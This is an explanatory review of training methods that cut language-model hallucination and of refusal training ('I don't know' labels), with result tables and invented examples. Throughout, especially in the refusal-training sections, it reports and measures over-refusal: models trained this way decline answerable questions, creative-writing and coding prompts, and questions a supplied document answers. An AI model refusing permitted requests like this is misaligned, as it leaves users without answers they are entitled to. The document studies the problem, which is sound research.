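The other methods check the answers before training on them. NOVA keeps or drops whole examples (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*). UNIT removes or flags individual claims (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025, *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*). Becker and colleagues developed two methods that rewrite answers, Recall Rewrite and Evidence Rewrite.

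An invented example shows how the results differ. A training set contains the request "Tell me about Ilse Marren" and a human answer with four true claims: she was a Danish botanist, she was born in 1871, she taught in Copenhagen, and she named 14 species of moss. The model consistently gets her profession and where she taught right, usually gets her birth year right, and always gets the number of moss species wrong. Its own draft gives her birth year as 1868 and correctly adds that she wrote a guide to ferns.

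| Method | Starting text | Resulting training answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | Human answer | Danish botanist, born in 1871, taught in Copenhagen, named 14 species of moss |
| FLAME | Model's draft | Danish botanist, born in 1868, taught in Copenhagen, wrote a guide to ferns |
| NOVA | Human answer | None, because NOVA drops the example |
| UNIT-cut | Human answer | Danish botanist, taught in Copenhagen |
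| UNIT-ref | Human answer | All four claims, then a note that the birth year and the number of species are uncertain |
| Recall Rewrite | Human answer | Danish botanist, born in 1871, taught in Copenhagen |
| Evidence Rewrite | Model's draft | Danish botanist, taught in Copenhagen, wrote a guide to ferns |
| HALT | Model's draft | The same three claims as Evidence Rewrite |

### Dropping whole examples

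NOVA scores how familiar each example is to the model. The model answers the instruction several times, and NOVA measures how much the answers differ. It represents each answer by the model's internal state at the last token and computes

F_ins = ½ log det Σ + constant

where Σ is the covariance matrix of those states. The value is low when the answers resemble each other.

NOVA also measures how well the training answer fits. A separate model sorts the sampled answers into groups with the same meaning, where two answers belong together if each implies the other. NOVA then finds the group that best matches the training answer and computes

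F_res = answers in that group ÷ all sampled answers

Familiarity is F_res divided by F_ins. If only one of ten drafts about Marren matches the human biography, F_res is 0.1, and NOVA will probably drop the example. This test is strict for long answers because one differing detail can stop two biographies from implying each other, even if the model knows most of what they contain.

Si and colleagues combined the familiarity ranking with a quality ranking from a model trained on expert preferences. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the top 5% of Alpaca's 52,002 examples. They measured factual precision, the share of claims that are true, with FActScore, which splits an answer into short claims and checks each one against evidence. The model scored 50.3% on biographies, compared with 42.4% after training on all of Alpaca.

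Much of that gain may come from selecting fewer and better examples. Three other filters that don't consider familiarity reached 47.9% to 48.2% with the same share of the data. Familiarity does add something, as Si and colleagues showed with a version of Alpaca whose answers came from GPT-4:

| Training data | Factual precision on biographies | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 41.9% | 64.3 |
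| Top 5% by quality | 43.7% | 65.2 |
| Top 5% by familiarity | 55.6% | 48.6 |
| Top 5% by both | 50.5% | 64.6 |

Selecting examples only for their familiarity to the model gave the most truthful biographies but made the model much worse at following instructions, evidently because the familiar examples were not the best ones for teaching it how to answer.

### Cutting or flagging uncertain claims

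Dropping the Marren example also discards two claims the model knows well. UNIT avoids this by splitting each human answer into claims and estimating the model's uncertainty about each one from its token probabilities. For each token in a claim, it compares the alternatives the model considers likely:

CCP = probability of alternatives with the same meaning ÷ probability of alternatives with the same or a contradictory meaning

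CCP stands for claim-conditioned probability. The uncertainty of a claim is 1 minus the product of the CCP values of its tokens.

Suppose that after "Marren was born in", the model gives 1871 a probability of 70%, other years 25%, and words that begin a different kind of statement, such as a place name, 5%. If the year is a single token, its CCP is 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.25), or about 0.74. If the model is certain of every other token, the claim's uncertainty is about 0.26.

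Wu and colleagues label the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the dataset as unfamiliar. UNIT-cut removes these claims, and another model rewrites the rest as a fluent answer. Because the cut-off is relative, UNIT-cut removes as many claims for a model that knows nearly everything in the data as for one that knows very little.

They tested this on LFRQA, a set of long answers to questions from seven fields. They checked claims in biographies and in descriptions of 500 entities from WildHalu, a benchmark built from things people ask chatbots about. They also had GPT-4o compare each answer with a reference model's answer and choose the more informative one, ignoring whether the claims were true. The informativeness score is the percentage of wins plus half the percentage of ties.

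| Model and test | True claims, full answers | True claims, UNIT-cut | Informativeness, full answers | Informativeness, UNIT-cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, biographies | 50.2% | 70.5% | 15.6 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WildHalu | 73.8% | 88.9% | 18.8 | 10.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, biographies | 49.6% | 54.4% | 47.5 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, WildHalu | 80.6% | 83.1% | 39.9 | 45.2 |

Llama became much more truthful but less informative. Qwen's truthfulness improved less, perhaps because it was already familiar with more of the data. Qwen became less informative on biographies but more informative on WildHalu.

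UNIT-ref keeps the whole answer and adds a section with a list of the uncertain claims or, if there are more than ten, a statement that the model is unsure of most of the answer. After this training, the answers themselves were about as truthful and informative as before, so the benefit depends on whether the flagged claims are the false ones.

Wu and colleagues found that the models' flags barely distinguished false claims from true ones. They averaged the share of false claims flagged and the share of true claims left unflagged. Random flagging would score 50% on this measure, and the models scored 49% to 55%. The models scored higher, 57% to 72%, at flagging claims with high measured uncertainty, but many false claims had low uncertainty. Even the best cut-off on measured uncertainty would have scored only 57% to 66% at separating true claims from false ones.

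### Keeping what the model can recall

Token probabilities depend on a claim's wording and position, so Recall Rewrite tests the model's knowledge with questions instead. It resembles SLiCK, but applies to each claim in a long answer:

1. GPT-5-mini splits the human answer into claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions.
2. It writes five questions about each remaining claim.
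3. The pretrained model answers each question twice.
4. GPT-5-mini judges whether each answer implies the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.
5. The claim counts as known if at least two questions got an answer that implies it and at most two got an answer that contradicts it.
6. GPT-5-mini rewrites the human answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

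In the Marren example, suppose eight of the ten answers about her birth year are 1871 and two are 1868, with the two 1868 answers given to different questions. All five questions got at least one supporting answer and only two got a contradicting one, so the claim stays. All ten answers about the moss species are wrong, so that claim is removed.

In Evidence Rewrite, the model expands its own draft into a longer answer, GPT-4o-mini checks each claim against Wikipedia, and a rewriter keeps only the supported claims. The final answer can therefore include true facts that the human answer left out, such as Marren's guide to ferns. It can also include a lucky guess, since the method checks only whether a claim is true.

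When Becker and colleagues applied Recall Rewrite to OASST1 for Qwen 3 4B, it kept 79.4% of the claims that required knowledge. Some of the claims it removed were true. For example, one human answer correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Recall Rewrite removed this claim as unknown because the model's answer was 27% every time, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy.

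Other removals were mistakes. For the claim that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596, the model gave the right year in nine of ten answers. But the questions also asked for the city, and three answers named the wrong one, so the claim was removed. Of the 8,199 removed claims, 19% had no contradicting answers.

The rewriter also turned 302 of the 3,467 answers into refusals, including some answers it should have kept. It replaced the answer to a logic puzzle about pizza even though it had removed no claims from it, and 95 of the refusals replaced answers that contained code. The fine-tuned model in turn refused 30 of the 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of those 30 were creative-writing tasks. Its average over four general benchmarks fell only slightly, from 69.8 to 68.9.

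The procedure cost about $44 in GPT-5-mini fees, or 1.3 cents per example. Becker and colleagues consider it too expensive for large training sets.

### Stopping where the model goes wrong

Recall Rewrite and UNIT treat claims as separate facts, which suits biographies better than mathematics. In a calculation, one wrong step can make every later step wrong. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that must compute a = 2 + 2 and then b = a + 1. If it writes a = 3, it may then assign high confidence to b = 4, because b = 4 follows from a = 3.

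HALT splits the model's own draft into fragments, such as single facts, steps or lines of code. For biographies, Llama 3 405B checks each fragment against the person's Wikipedia article, and HALT deletes the wrong ones. For mathematics, medicine and code, Llama 3 405B compares the draft with a reference solution to find the first mistake, and HALT replaces that fragment and everything after it with "Unsure from here".

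In one of their examples, the question is what fraction of a rectangle a triangle with the same base and height occupies. If the model's draft correctly calculates the two areas, 20 and 40, but then gives the fraction as "20 square units", the training answer stops after the two areas.

The designer can make the model more or less cautious by choosing which draft to use. Franzmeyer and colleagues sampled five drafts per question and ranked them by correctness. A less accurate draft leaves fewer fragments after checking, so training on it makes the model more cautious. The researchers excluded the two worst drafts because training on them could produce a model that gave almost no correct information.

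They also checked Llama 3 405B's judgments against 300 hand-labelled answers for each task. On average, it mislabelled 0.27 of the 9.6 fragments in each biography but 1.14 of the 7.9 lines in each coding answer, so the coding results are less certain.

When they trained Llama 3 70B on all four tasks with a cautious setting, the share of correct fragments rose from 51% to 87%. Completeness, the number of correct fragments divided by the number a full answer needs, was 25%, which they give as 53% of the level under standard fine-tuning. For an answer that needs ten fragments, these averages imply roughly the following:

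| Training | Correct fragments | Wrong fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| HALT | 2.5 | 0.4 |

HALT removed about nine-tenths of the wrong fragments but also nearly half of the correct ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a wrong statement does much more harm than a missing one, as in medicine, but not if the user can easily check the answer.

A variant of HALT keeps the full answer and marks the uncertain fragments. Leaving out the marked fragments gave about the same correctness as ordinary HALT, while including them gave about the same completeness as standard fine-tuning. These marks look much better than the near-random flags from UNIT-ref. Part of the difference may be that HALT's training labels come from comparison with reference answers, not from the model's uncertainty. The tasks also differ, since Franzmeyer and colleagues tested this variant on mathematics,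 medicine and code, but not on biographies.

### Do shorter answers only look more accurate?

The main objection to all these methods is that a model can raise its precision by saying less. A biography that states only that Marren was a botanist is 100% accurate and nearly useless. To answer this objection, researchers have to count true claims as well as false ones.

NOVA does best on this test. Its biographies contained slightly more claims than those from the model trained on all of Alpaca (17.9 compared with 17.1), and neither model refused any requests. Shorter answers therefore can't explain its higher precision.

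Becker and colleagues applied several of the other methods to the same model and data, which makes them easier to compare. The table shows the results for 500 biographies. The numbers of false claims are approximate, calculated from the numbers of true claims and the percentages, and they exclude claims that the evidence couldn't settle.

| Training answers | Refusals | True claims | False claims | Share true |
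|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% |

UNIT-cut removed about 2,900 false claims while losing only 18 true ones, so the objection doesn't apply to it here. Recall Rewrite removed about 7,000 false claims but lost half of the true ones. On WildHalu, where the original model was already right more often, Recall Rewrite removed about 1,300 false claims but lost about 1,900 true ones. UNIT-cut removed about 600 false claims and again kept the number of true ones steady.

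Becker and colleagues also report FActScores, which make Recall Rewrite look better than the claim counts do. On biographies, Recall Rewrite scored 76.4% and the human answers scored 34.1%, but their version of FActScore counts every refusal as a fully supported answer, and Recall Rewrite refused half of the requests. They acknowledge this and describe the result as a more conservative response policy rather than better factual writing at equal coverage.

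At least nearly all of the refusals concerned people about whom the standard model fabricated claims. The biographies that the Recall Rewrite model did write averaged about 10 true and 8 false claims, compared with 10 true and 18 false for the standard model. However, the people it still wrote about were probably better known, which would explain some of this difference even if the way it writes had not changed.

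Recall Rewrite's advantage on biographies depends heavily on training the model to refuse whole requests. When Becker and colleagues reduced the number of refusals in the Recall Rewrite training data from 302 to 100, the model refused to write 66 biographies instead of 252, and the share of true claims fell from 56.2% to 43.9%. That is slightly below UNIT-cut's share, and UNIT-cut also produced about 2,000 more true claims.

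Refusal examples don't work alone, though. Becker and colleagues trained three models on the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, varying only which knowledge-dependent claims they kept in the other answers.

| Known share of these claims | Claims per training answer | Biographies refused | True claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
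| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The model that learned only from known claims refused far more often, even though all three were trained on the same number of refusals. It also had the longest training answers, so its higher precision can't come from imitating shorter ones. This is the most direct evidence that matching answers to the model's knowledge matters. Partial cleaning may achieve little, because the 50% and 0% models had almost the same precision. However, the evidence comes from one small model, and its best-matched version made the fewest true claims.

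Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the length objection with a different control. They trained models on answers from which they had cut fragments off the end at random, until the average length matched HALT's. They compared the results using the F1 score, which combines the share of correct fragments with completeness. If an answer has g fragments, c of them correct, and a full answer needs d, then

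F1 = 2c ÷ (g + d)

At equal length, a higher F1 score therefore means more correct fragments. These are the scores for Llama 3 70B:

| Task | Standard fine-tuning | Random trimming | HALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Medical questions | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Coding | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

HALT was clearly better than random trimming on biographies, so it mattered which claims it removed, not just how much it shortened the answers. It was no better than random trimming on medical questions, probably because the model already knew more of the material, which left far fewer errors to remove. Before fine-tuning, 84% of the fragments in the model's medical answers were correct, compared with 31% in its biographies.

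## How is a model taught to say "I don't know", and why does it overdo it?

The usual way to teach a model to abstain is to find the questions it gets wrong, change their training answers to "I don't know", and fine-tune it on the edited data. The model then fabricates far less, but it also abstains on many questions it could have answered correctly. Much of this over-refusal comes from the labels, which depend on a crude test of what the model could answer before fine-tuning.

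### The basic recipe

Refusal training starts with a set of questions and reference answers, and has four steps:

1. Ask the model each question, once or several times.
2. Calculate the share of its answers that match the reference answer.
3. If that share is below a threshold, replace the reference answer with "I don't know". Otherwise, keep it.
4. Fine-tune the model on all the questions with their new answers.

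Suppose the threshold is one half and the model answers each question ten times. If it places Milan in Italy all ten times, the training answer stays "Italy". If it never names the right county for Benedict, the training answer becomes "I don't know". Recall Rewrite and HALT can remove one claim and keep the rest, but this recipe replaces the whole answer, so it suits short factual questions better than biographies.

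Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced the version that later researchers often use as a baseline, in *R-Tuning*. They asked the model each training question once, sorted the questions by whether it answered correctly, and tried two ways of writing the training answers. In the replacement method, the target for a question the model got wrong is one of 16 stock phrases, such as "It is impossible to know". In the padding method, every question keeps its correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model got it right and "I am unsure" if it didn't.

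Zhang and colleagues preferred padding because it uses every correct answer in the dataset and gives the user both an answer and a level of confidence. However, padding also trains the model to state facts it doesn't know, which Gekhman and colleagues found harmful. Training for only one epoch may have kept the damage small.

The replacement version shows the cost of abstaining more clearly. Zhang and colleagues tested it on ParaRel, a set of factual questions such as which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They trained on questions from some fields and tested on new questions from both those fields and others. Their accuracy and answer rates for LLaMA 13B imply these results per hundred questions:

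| Test questions | Correct, standard SFT | Wrong, standard SFT | Correct, refusal training | Wrong, refusal training | Abstained, refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same fields | 66.5 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 5.7 | 56.0 |
| ParaRel, other fields | 41.8 | 58.2 | 23.0 | 7.2 | 69.8 |
| MMLU, same fields | 43.0 | 57.0 | 24.4 | 18.1 | 57.5 |
| MMLU, other fields | 51.2 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 15.8 | 51.7 |

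On test questions from ParaRel's training fields, refusal training removed more than four-fifths of the wrong answers given after standard fine-tuning, but also over two-fifths of the correct ones. The model answered 42% of these questions correctly before any fine-tuning and attempted 44% after refusal training, so it apparently learned to attempt about as many questions as it could originally answer. But standard fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 67%, so the original model's failures did not reliably predict what it could answer after a little training.

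For the padding version, Zhang and colleagues ranked the answers by the model's confidence and calculated average precision, which is higher when correct answers are ranked above incorrect ones. In ParaRel's training fields, LLaMA 13B scored 94.4 with padding and 94.0 with standard SFT. In the other fields, its gain was larger (77.3 compared with 64.1), but the 7-billion-parameter model did worse with padding than without it.

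They also tested a way to sort the questions without reference answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers get "I am unsure". This version generally scored slightly higher than the original, but it counts a model as sure even if the model gives the same wrong answer ten times.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a related procedure that Meta used, called knowledge probing. The model writes factual questions about passages from its pretraining data, answers each question several times, and judges the answers against the passage. If the answers are consistently wrong and informative rather than vague, the model writes a refusal to use as the training answer. Because the model has already trained on these passages, the refusals cover facts that it failed to store or can't recall.

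### Why changing the labels changes the behaviour

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why this works. When a model can't look up an answer in its weights, as with John Estes's birth year, it learns what they call a blind guess, the kind of answer such questions usually have. In SFT, the best blind guess is the set of probabilities P that minimises

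−Σ log P(yᵢ)

where the sum covers the unfamiliar training examples and yᵢ is the target answer of each. The minimum is where P(y) equals the share of those examples whose answer is y. If every unfamiliar example has the answer "I don't know", the best guess is to say "I don't know" every time. If the answers are real birthplaces, the best guess is to name birthplaces in proportion to how often they occur. That may be why a standard fine-tuned model in the R-Tuning experiments gave New York as the birthplace of Blaine Willenborg, who was born in Miami.

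To test this, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, the answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were split equally between B and C. The best blind guess on those unfamiliar questions is to give B and C a 50% chance each, which gives an average loss of 0.69. Spreading the probability evenly over all four letters would give a loss of 1.39.

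Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on evenly spread answers moved towards 25% for each letter, while the other moved towards 50% each for B and C. Since the training sets differed only in their unfamiliar examples, those examples must have determined how the models guessed.

Kang and colleagues then used TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and measured familiarity by how many of 12 sampled answers the pretrained model got wrong. They compared three training sets:

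- All questions had their correct answers. The model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- Unfamiliar questions had "I don't know" as their answer. The model abstained more as the test questions became less familiar.
- The same number of questions had "I don't know" as their answer, but regardless of familiarity. The model abstained at about the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

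The number of abstentions in the data therefore can't explain the result, because it was equal in the last two sets. What mattered was which questions they were attached to. This supports the idea that the habit of guessing is narrow and affects only unfamiliar questions. Refusal training uses the same mechanism to attach a better response to unfamiliar questions. (Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in RL fine-tuning, where the rewards determine the best blind guess.)

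### Similar questions with opposite labels

A model taught to abstain on unfamiliar questions also abstains on some familiar ones, because it can't tell the two apart perfectly. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) cite an earlier experiment in which refusal training lowered accuracy from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries. They attribute the excess refusals to two kinds of conflict in the training data.

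In a static conflict, similar questions get opposite labels. In an invented example, a model gives the right birthplace for the painter Anna Rovik five times out of ten and for the painter Jonas Telle four times out of ten. If the threshold for keeping an answer is one half, the training answer for Rovik stays "Bergen" and the one for Telle becomes "I don't know". Yet the model's accuracy is nearly the same on both questions, and it may represent them in nearly the same way.

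If the model can't tell such questions apart, then by the blind-guess formula it will give "I don't know" a probability equal to the share of them labeled that way. Zhu and colleagues used four abstentions for every ordinary answer in their training data. If borderline questions had the same ratio, the model would give "I don't know" a probability of 80% on all of them. A model that always outputs its most probable answer would then abstain on Rovik too, even though it often knew her birthplace.

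To find out how common these conflicts are, Zhu and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of questions labelled "I don't know" with those of questions that kept their answers. A substantial share of the "I don't know" questions had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with a question that kept its answer. Some of that similarity may come from shared wording and format, since Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that raw cosine similarity can overstate how much two questions interfere.

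Zhu and colleagues argue that certainty, meaning how consistent the model's answers are, is a better basis for selection than correctness, because certainty changes smoothly with the model's internal state while correctness can jump. This argument is weaker than they suggest, since the probability of the correct answer also changes smoothly. The jump appears only when the researcher applies a threshold to judge the answer right or wrong. It is still a problem for refusal training, which sorts every question by whether the model gets it right or wrong.

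### Knowledge that changes during training

In a dynamic conflict, the label is right when the researcher assigns it but becomes wrong during training. Suppose the model at first names Telle's birthplace correctly only four times out of ten, because it often misunderstands what kind of answer the question needs. After fine-tuning on other questions, it would get the birthplace right seven times out of ten. The label is still "I don't know", so further training teaches the model to withhold an answer it can now give.

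The R-Tuning results on ParaRel fit this explanation. Zhu and colleagues tested it more directly by fine-tuning a model only on questions it already answered correctly and with high certainty, which they call rehearsal training. This shouldn't teach the model new facts, so any improvement on other questions suggests that it is using its existing knowledge better. On MMLU, correctness improved on up to 69% of the questions where it had started below 0.5.

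That figure probably exaggerates the problem. Correctness on multiple-choice questions is measured as the probability of the right option, and even a tiny increase counts, so random changes alone could raise about half of the values. On TriviaQA, where correctness is the share of ten sampled answers that are right, it rose for only 12% to 23% of the questions that started below 0.5, depending on how many rehearsal examples the researchers used.

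### Filtering out the conflicts

CRaFT, the method from Zhu and colleagues, removes both kinds of conflict from the data before refusal training. After the rehearsal, it applies two filters:

1. Among questions below the correctness threshold, drop those on which the model improved during rehearsal.
2. Rank the remaining questions by certainty. Keep the most certain of those with ordinary answers and the least certain of those labelled "I don't know".

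For open questions, certainty is the average similarity in meaning between pairs of the ten sampled answers. The table shows how CRaFT would probably treat five questions, with invented numbers:

| Question | Correct before rehearsal | Correct after rehearsal | Sampled answers | Training answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is Milan? | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | All the same | Italy |
| Where was Anna Rovik born? | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Varied | None (too uncertain) |
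| Where was Jonas Telle born? | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | Varied | None (improved) |
| Where is Benedict? | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Ten different places | "I don't know" |
| Who designed the Harbour Street bridge? | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | The same wrong name | None (too consistent) |

The paper gives two conflicting rules for which questions to drop, so anyone reproducing the method has to choose one. The published algorithm drops questions whose correctness improves or stays the same, which would exclude the Benedict question and every other question the model never gets right. A figure caption describes dropping only those that improve, and the table follows the caption.

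The bridge question shows a more serious limitation of CRaFT. When a model gives the same wrong name ten times, CRaFT tends to leave the question out of the training data, even though such confident errors most need correcting. Meta's procedure instead looks for questions to which the model consistently gives informative but wrong answers.

These are the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, as percentages of all test questions:

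| Method | MMLU, correct | MMLU, wrong | TriviaQA, correct | TriviaQA, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8 | 33.1 | 66.8 | 33.2 |
| Original model, prompted to abstain if unsure | 50.0 | 17.0 | 53.9 | 20.8 |
| Standard SFT | 69.5 | 30.5 | 55.0 | 38.1 |
| Basic refusal training | 63.9 | 21.6 | 45.4 | 13.2 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 43.5 | 10.9 |

Although Zhu and colleagues designed CRaFT to reduce over-refusal, it produced fewer correct answers than basic refusal training on both tests. On MMLU, it left 37% of the questions unanswered, compared with 15% for basic refusal training. But it also produced far fewer wrong answers.

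To weigh the lost correct answers against the avoided wrong ones, Zhu and colleagues use a score that works out as

correct − wrong × (original correct ÷ original wrong)

The original model gave about two correct answers for each wrong one on MMLU, so each wrong answer cancels two correct ones in the scoring. CRaFT scores 34.0 and basic refusal training scores 20.4. If each wrong answer cancelled only one correct answer, the scores would be nearly equal, at 43.7 and 42.3.

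Selecting by certainty accounted for most of CRaFT's advantage on MMLU, but on TriviaQA the rehearsal filter alone gave almost the same result as both filters together. Neither filter helped much on Natural Questions, which the researchers did not use for training. There, simply prompting the original model to abstain did better than CRaFT by the researchers' own score, with 31.1% correct and 38.6% wrong answers, compared with 19.0% and 27.5% for CRaFT.

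GRAIT, a refusal-training method from 2025, selects examples using gradients. An example's gradient is the direction and size of the change it would make to the model's weights, so comparing gradients is a more direct way to find examples that would change the weights in opposite directions.

### Removing borderline questions

Another way to find borderline questions is to look at the model's internal state. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, do this with a method called GeoDe:

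1. Ask the model 10,000 TriviaQA questions and record which ones it answers correctly.
2. Train a linear classifier, or probe, to predict correctness from the model's hidden state, the vector in its last layer just before it starts to answer.
3. Apply the probe to the remaining training questions and keep the quarter it classifies most clearly.
4. Keep the correct answer if the probe predicts success, and use "I don't know" if it predicts failure.
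5. Fine-tune the model on these examples.

The probe draws a boundary between known and unknown questions. For a hidden state x, the distance from that boundary is

d(x) = |w·x + b| ÷ ‖w‖

where w and b are the numbers the probe learned. As an invented example with only two dimensions, let w be (3, 4) and b be −5. A question with the hidden state (3, 4) is at a distance of 20 ÷ 5 = 4, so GeoDe might keep it. One with the hidden state (1, 0.6) is at a distance of 0.4 ÷ 5 = 0.08, so GeoDe would drop it as borderline. For the questions nearest the boundary, the probe's predictions were only slightly better than chance.

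An and colleagues measure how well a model answers the questions it originally got right and how well it abstains on those it got wrong, then combine the two into a score out of 100. On TriviaQA, Qwen3 8B scored as follows:

| Questions used for refusal training | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Random selection (R-Tuning) | 75.0 |
| Quarter nearest the boundary | 73.2 |
| Middle quarter | 74.6 |
| Quarter farthest from the boundary (GeoDe) | 77.6 |
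| Questions with ten sampled answers all right or all wrong | 76.2 |

Borderline questions therefore seem to harm refusal training, but only modestly. The last row also shows that a designer can get almost half of GeoDe's gain by sampling ten answers to each question, without looking at internal states. A version of GeoDe that uses the hidden state after the model has answered scored 75.6, lower than this simpler filter.

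Stricter filtering didn't help either. The score fell to 73.4 when An and colleagues kept an eighth of the questions and to 68.1 when they kept a sixteenth, which they attribute to too little training data. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, mostly on short questions, and acknowledge that over-refusal remains. Filtering can make the training labels more consistent, but the model will still have to respond when users ask borderline questions.

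### Refusal training and retrieved documents

Many assistants search for documents before they answer, which makes the labels less reliable. A model that doesn't know where Benedict is may still be able to read the answer in a document. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen 2.5 7B. The study sorted questions with a procedure based on SLiCK and counted HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown questions as ones the model should answer.

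They compared R-Tuning with fine-tuning on examples that include documents. In one version, all the documents were irrelevant, and the training answer was "I don't know" if the model didn't know the fact itself. In another, the documents were relevant and the training answer was always the correct one. The table shows the share of questions that each model should have answered but refused:

| Documents supplied | Original model | R-Tuning | Trained with irrelevant documents | Trained with relevant documents |
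|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10.5% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Ten irrelevant | 35.5% | 67.8% | 27.0% | 0% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 0% | 6.6% | 17.1% | 0% |

When given irrelevant documents, even the original model refused over a third of the questions it could have answered from its weights, and R-Tuning nearly doubled that share. The model trained with relevant documents never over-refused because it never refused any question. Given ten irrelevant documents, it responded appropriately to 40% of all questions, counting both correct answers and justified refusals as appropriate. The model trained with irrelevant documents responded appropriately to 62%.

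That model had the opposite problem when a relevant document was present. It refused 17% of the questions it should have answered, and its overall accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 86.3% for the original model. Zhou and colleagues think the refusal-trained models refuse questions they couldn't answer without a document, even when one supplies the answer. All of their fine-tuned models did worse than the original in this setting.

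An and colleagues found a similar drawback when the documents always contained the answer. R-Tuning reduced wrong answers from 28.8% to 11.8%, but it also reduced correct ones from 71.2% to 61.0%. GeoDe's best version reduced both further, to 9.2% and 55.8%. So if a model will use search, its training examples should probably include both relevant and irrelevant documents, with labels that depend on whether the model can answer from the documents or its own knowledge. Zhou and colleagues tried such a mixture. It almost eliminated over-refusal with irrelevant documents, but the model then refused only 6% of all questions and responded appropriately to 46%.

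Adding a check when the model answers gave a better balance. The check estimates the model's uncertainty without documents, compares it with the uncertainty when documents are present, and allows a refusal only if neither the model's own knowledge nor the documents seem sufficient. When the model trained with irrelevant documents was given ten irrelevant documents, the check raised appropriate responses from 62% to 73% and lowered over-refusal from 27% to 18%.

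### Do models detect their ignorance?

A refusal-trained model might abstain because it detects that it has no answer, or because the question shares features with those it learned to refuse, such as a recent date, an obscure name or a specialised subject. These explanations are hard to separate because models also tend to get questions with these features wrong. The difference matters for designing the data because a model that relies on surface cues will still fabricate answers to ordinary-looking questions and refuse unusual ones it could answer correctly.

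The R-Tuning results offer some evidence that models can detect gaps in their own knowledge. In ParaRel fields absent from the training data, the original LLaMA 13B answered 34% of all questions correctly, but 69% of those that the refusal-trained version answered. The refusals therefore tracked the original model's knowledge even in new fields. However, a model could produce much the same result by learning to attempt only the easier kinds of question, such as those about people's native languages, many of which it could guess from their names.

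Refusal-trained models also refuse most questions about things that don't exist. When Zhang and colleagues asked about invented concepts, such as the lifespan of an animal called the Leogoteo, LLaMA 13B refused 98% of the questions after R-Tuning and 2% after standard SFT. But the strange names are a cue to refuse, and the test has no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

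Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tried to separate refusals caused by missing knowledge from refusals caused by cues in the question, using 784 questions of three kinds: well-known older facts, obscure older facts, and facts from after the models' training data ends. Qwen3-1.7B refused 147 questions, all about the most recent facts. It refused none of the questions about obscure older facts, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong. Nearly every question about recent facts mentions a year, so the model seems to have reacted largely to dates.

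Dates can't fully explain the refusals, because the model refused only about a third of the recent questions it failed to answer correctly. On all the recent questions it failed, a probe of its hidden state distinguished refusals from wrong answers 9.6 percentage points more accurately than the best classifier using only the question's text and topic. Kazei interprets the probe's signal as the model preparing a particular opening, usually "As of my knowledge cutoff", rather than as general self-knowledge.

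Changing the hidden state supported that interpretation. When Kazei pushed it strongly towards refusal on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, every new reply began like a refusal, but in 70% of them the model went on to answer anyway. Pushing it the other way turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers, while 93% of originally correct answers stayed correct. The signal therefore controls how the model starts its reply, largely independently of whether it knows the fact.

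Other models may work differently. Kazei cites earlier research on Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the models refused by default, and recognising a name suppressed the refusal. Recognising a name involves more than a surface cue, but it doesn't mean the model knows the answer. A model that recognises a famous footballer might therefore invent a birthplace for him instead of saying it doesn't know.

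Llama 3.2 3B provides the best evidence for real self-knowledge. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, a probe of the model's hidden state was 24.9 points more accurate than the best text-based classifier at predicting whether the model would answer correctly. The margin was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 points for the larger Qwen3-4B, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Kazei points out that Meta's training included knowledge probing, while the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar.

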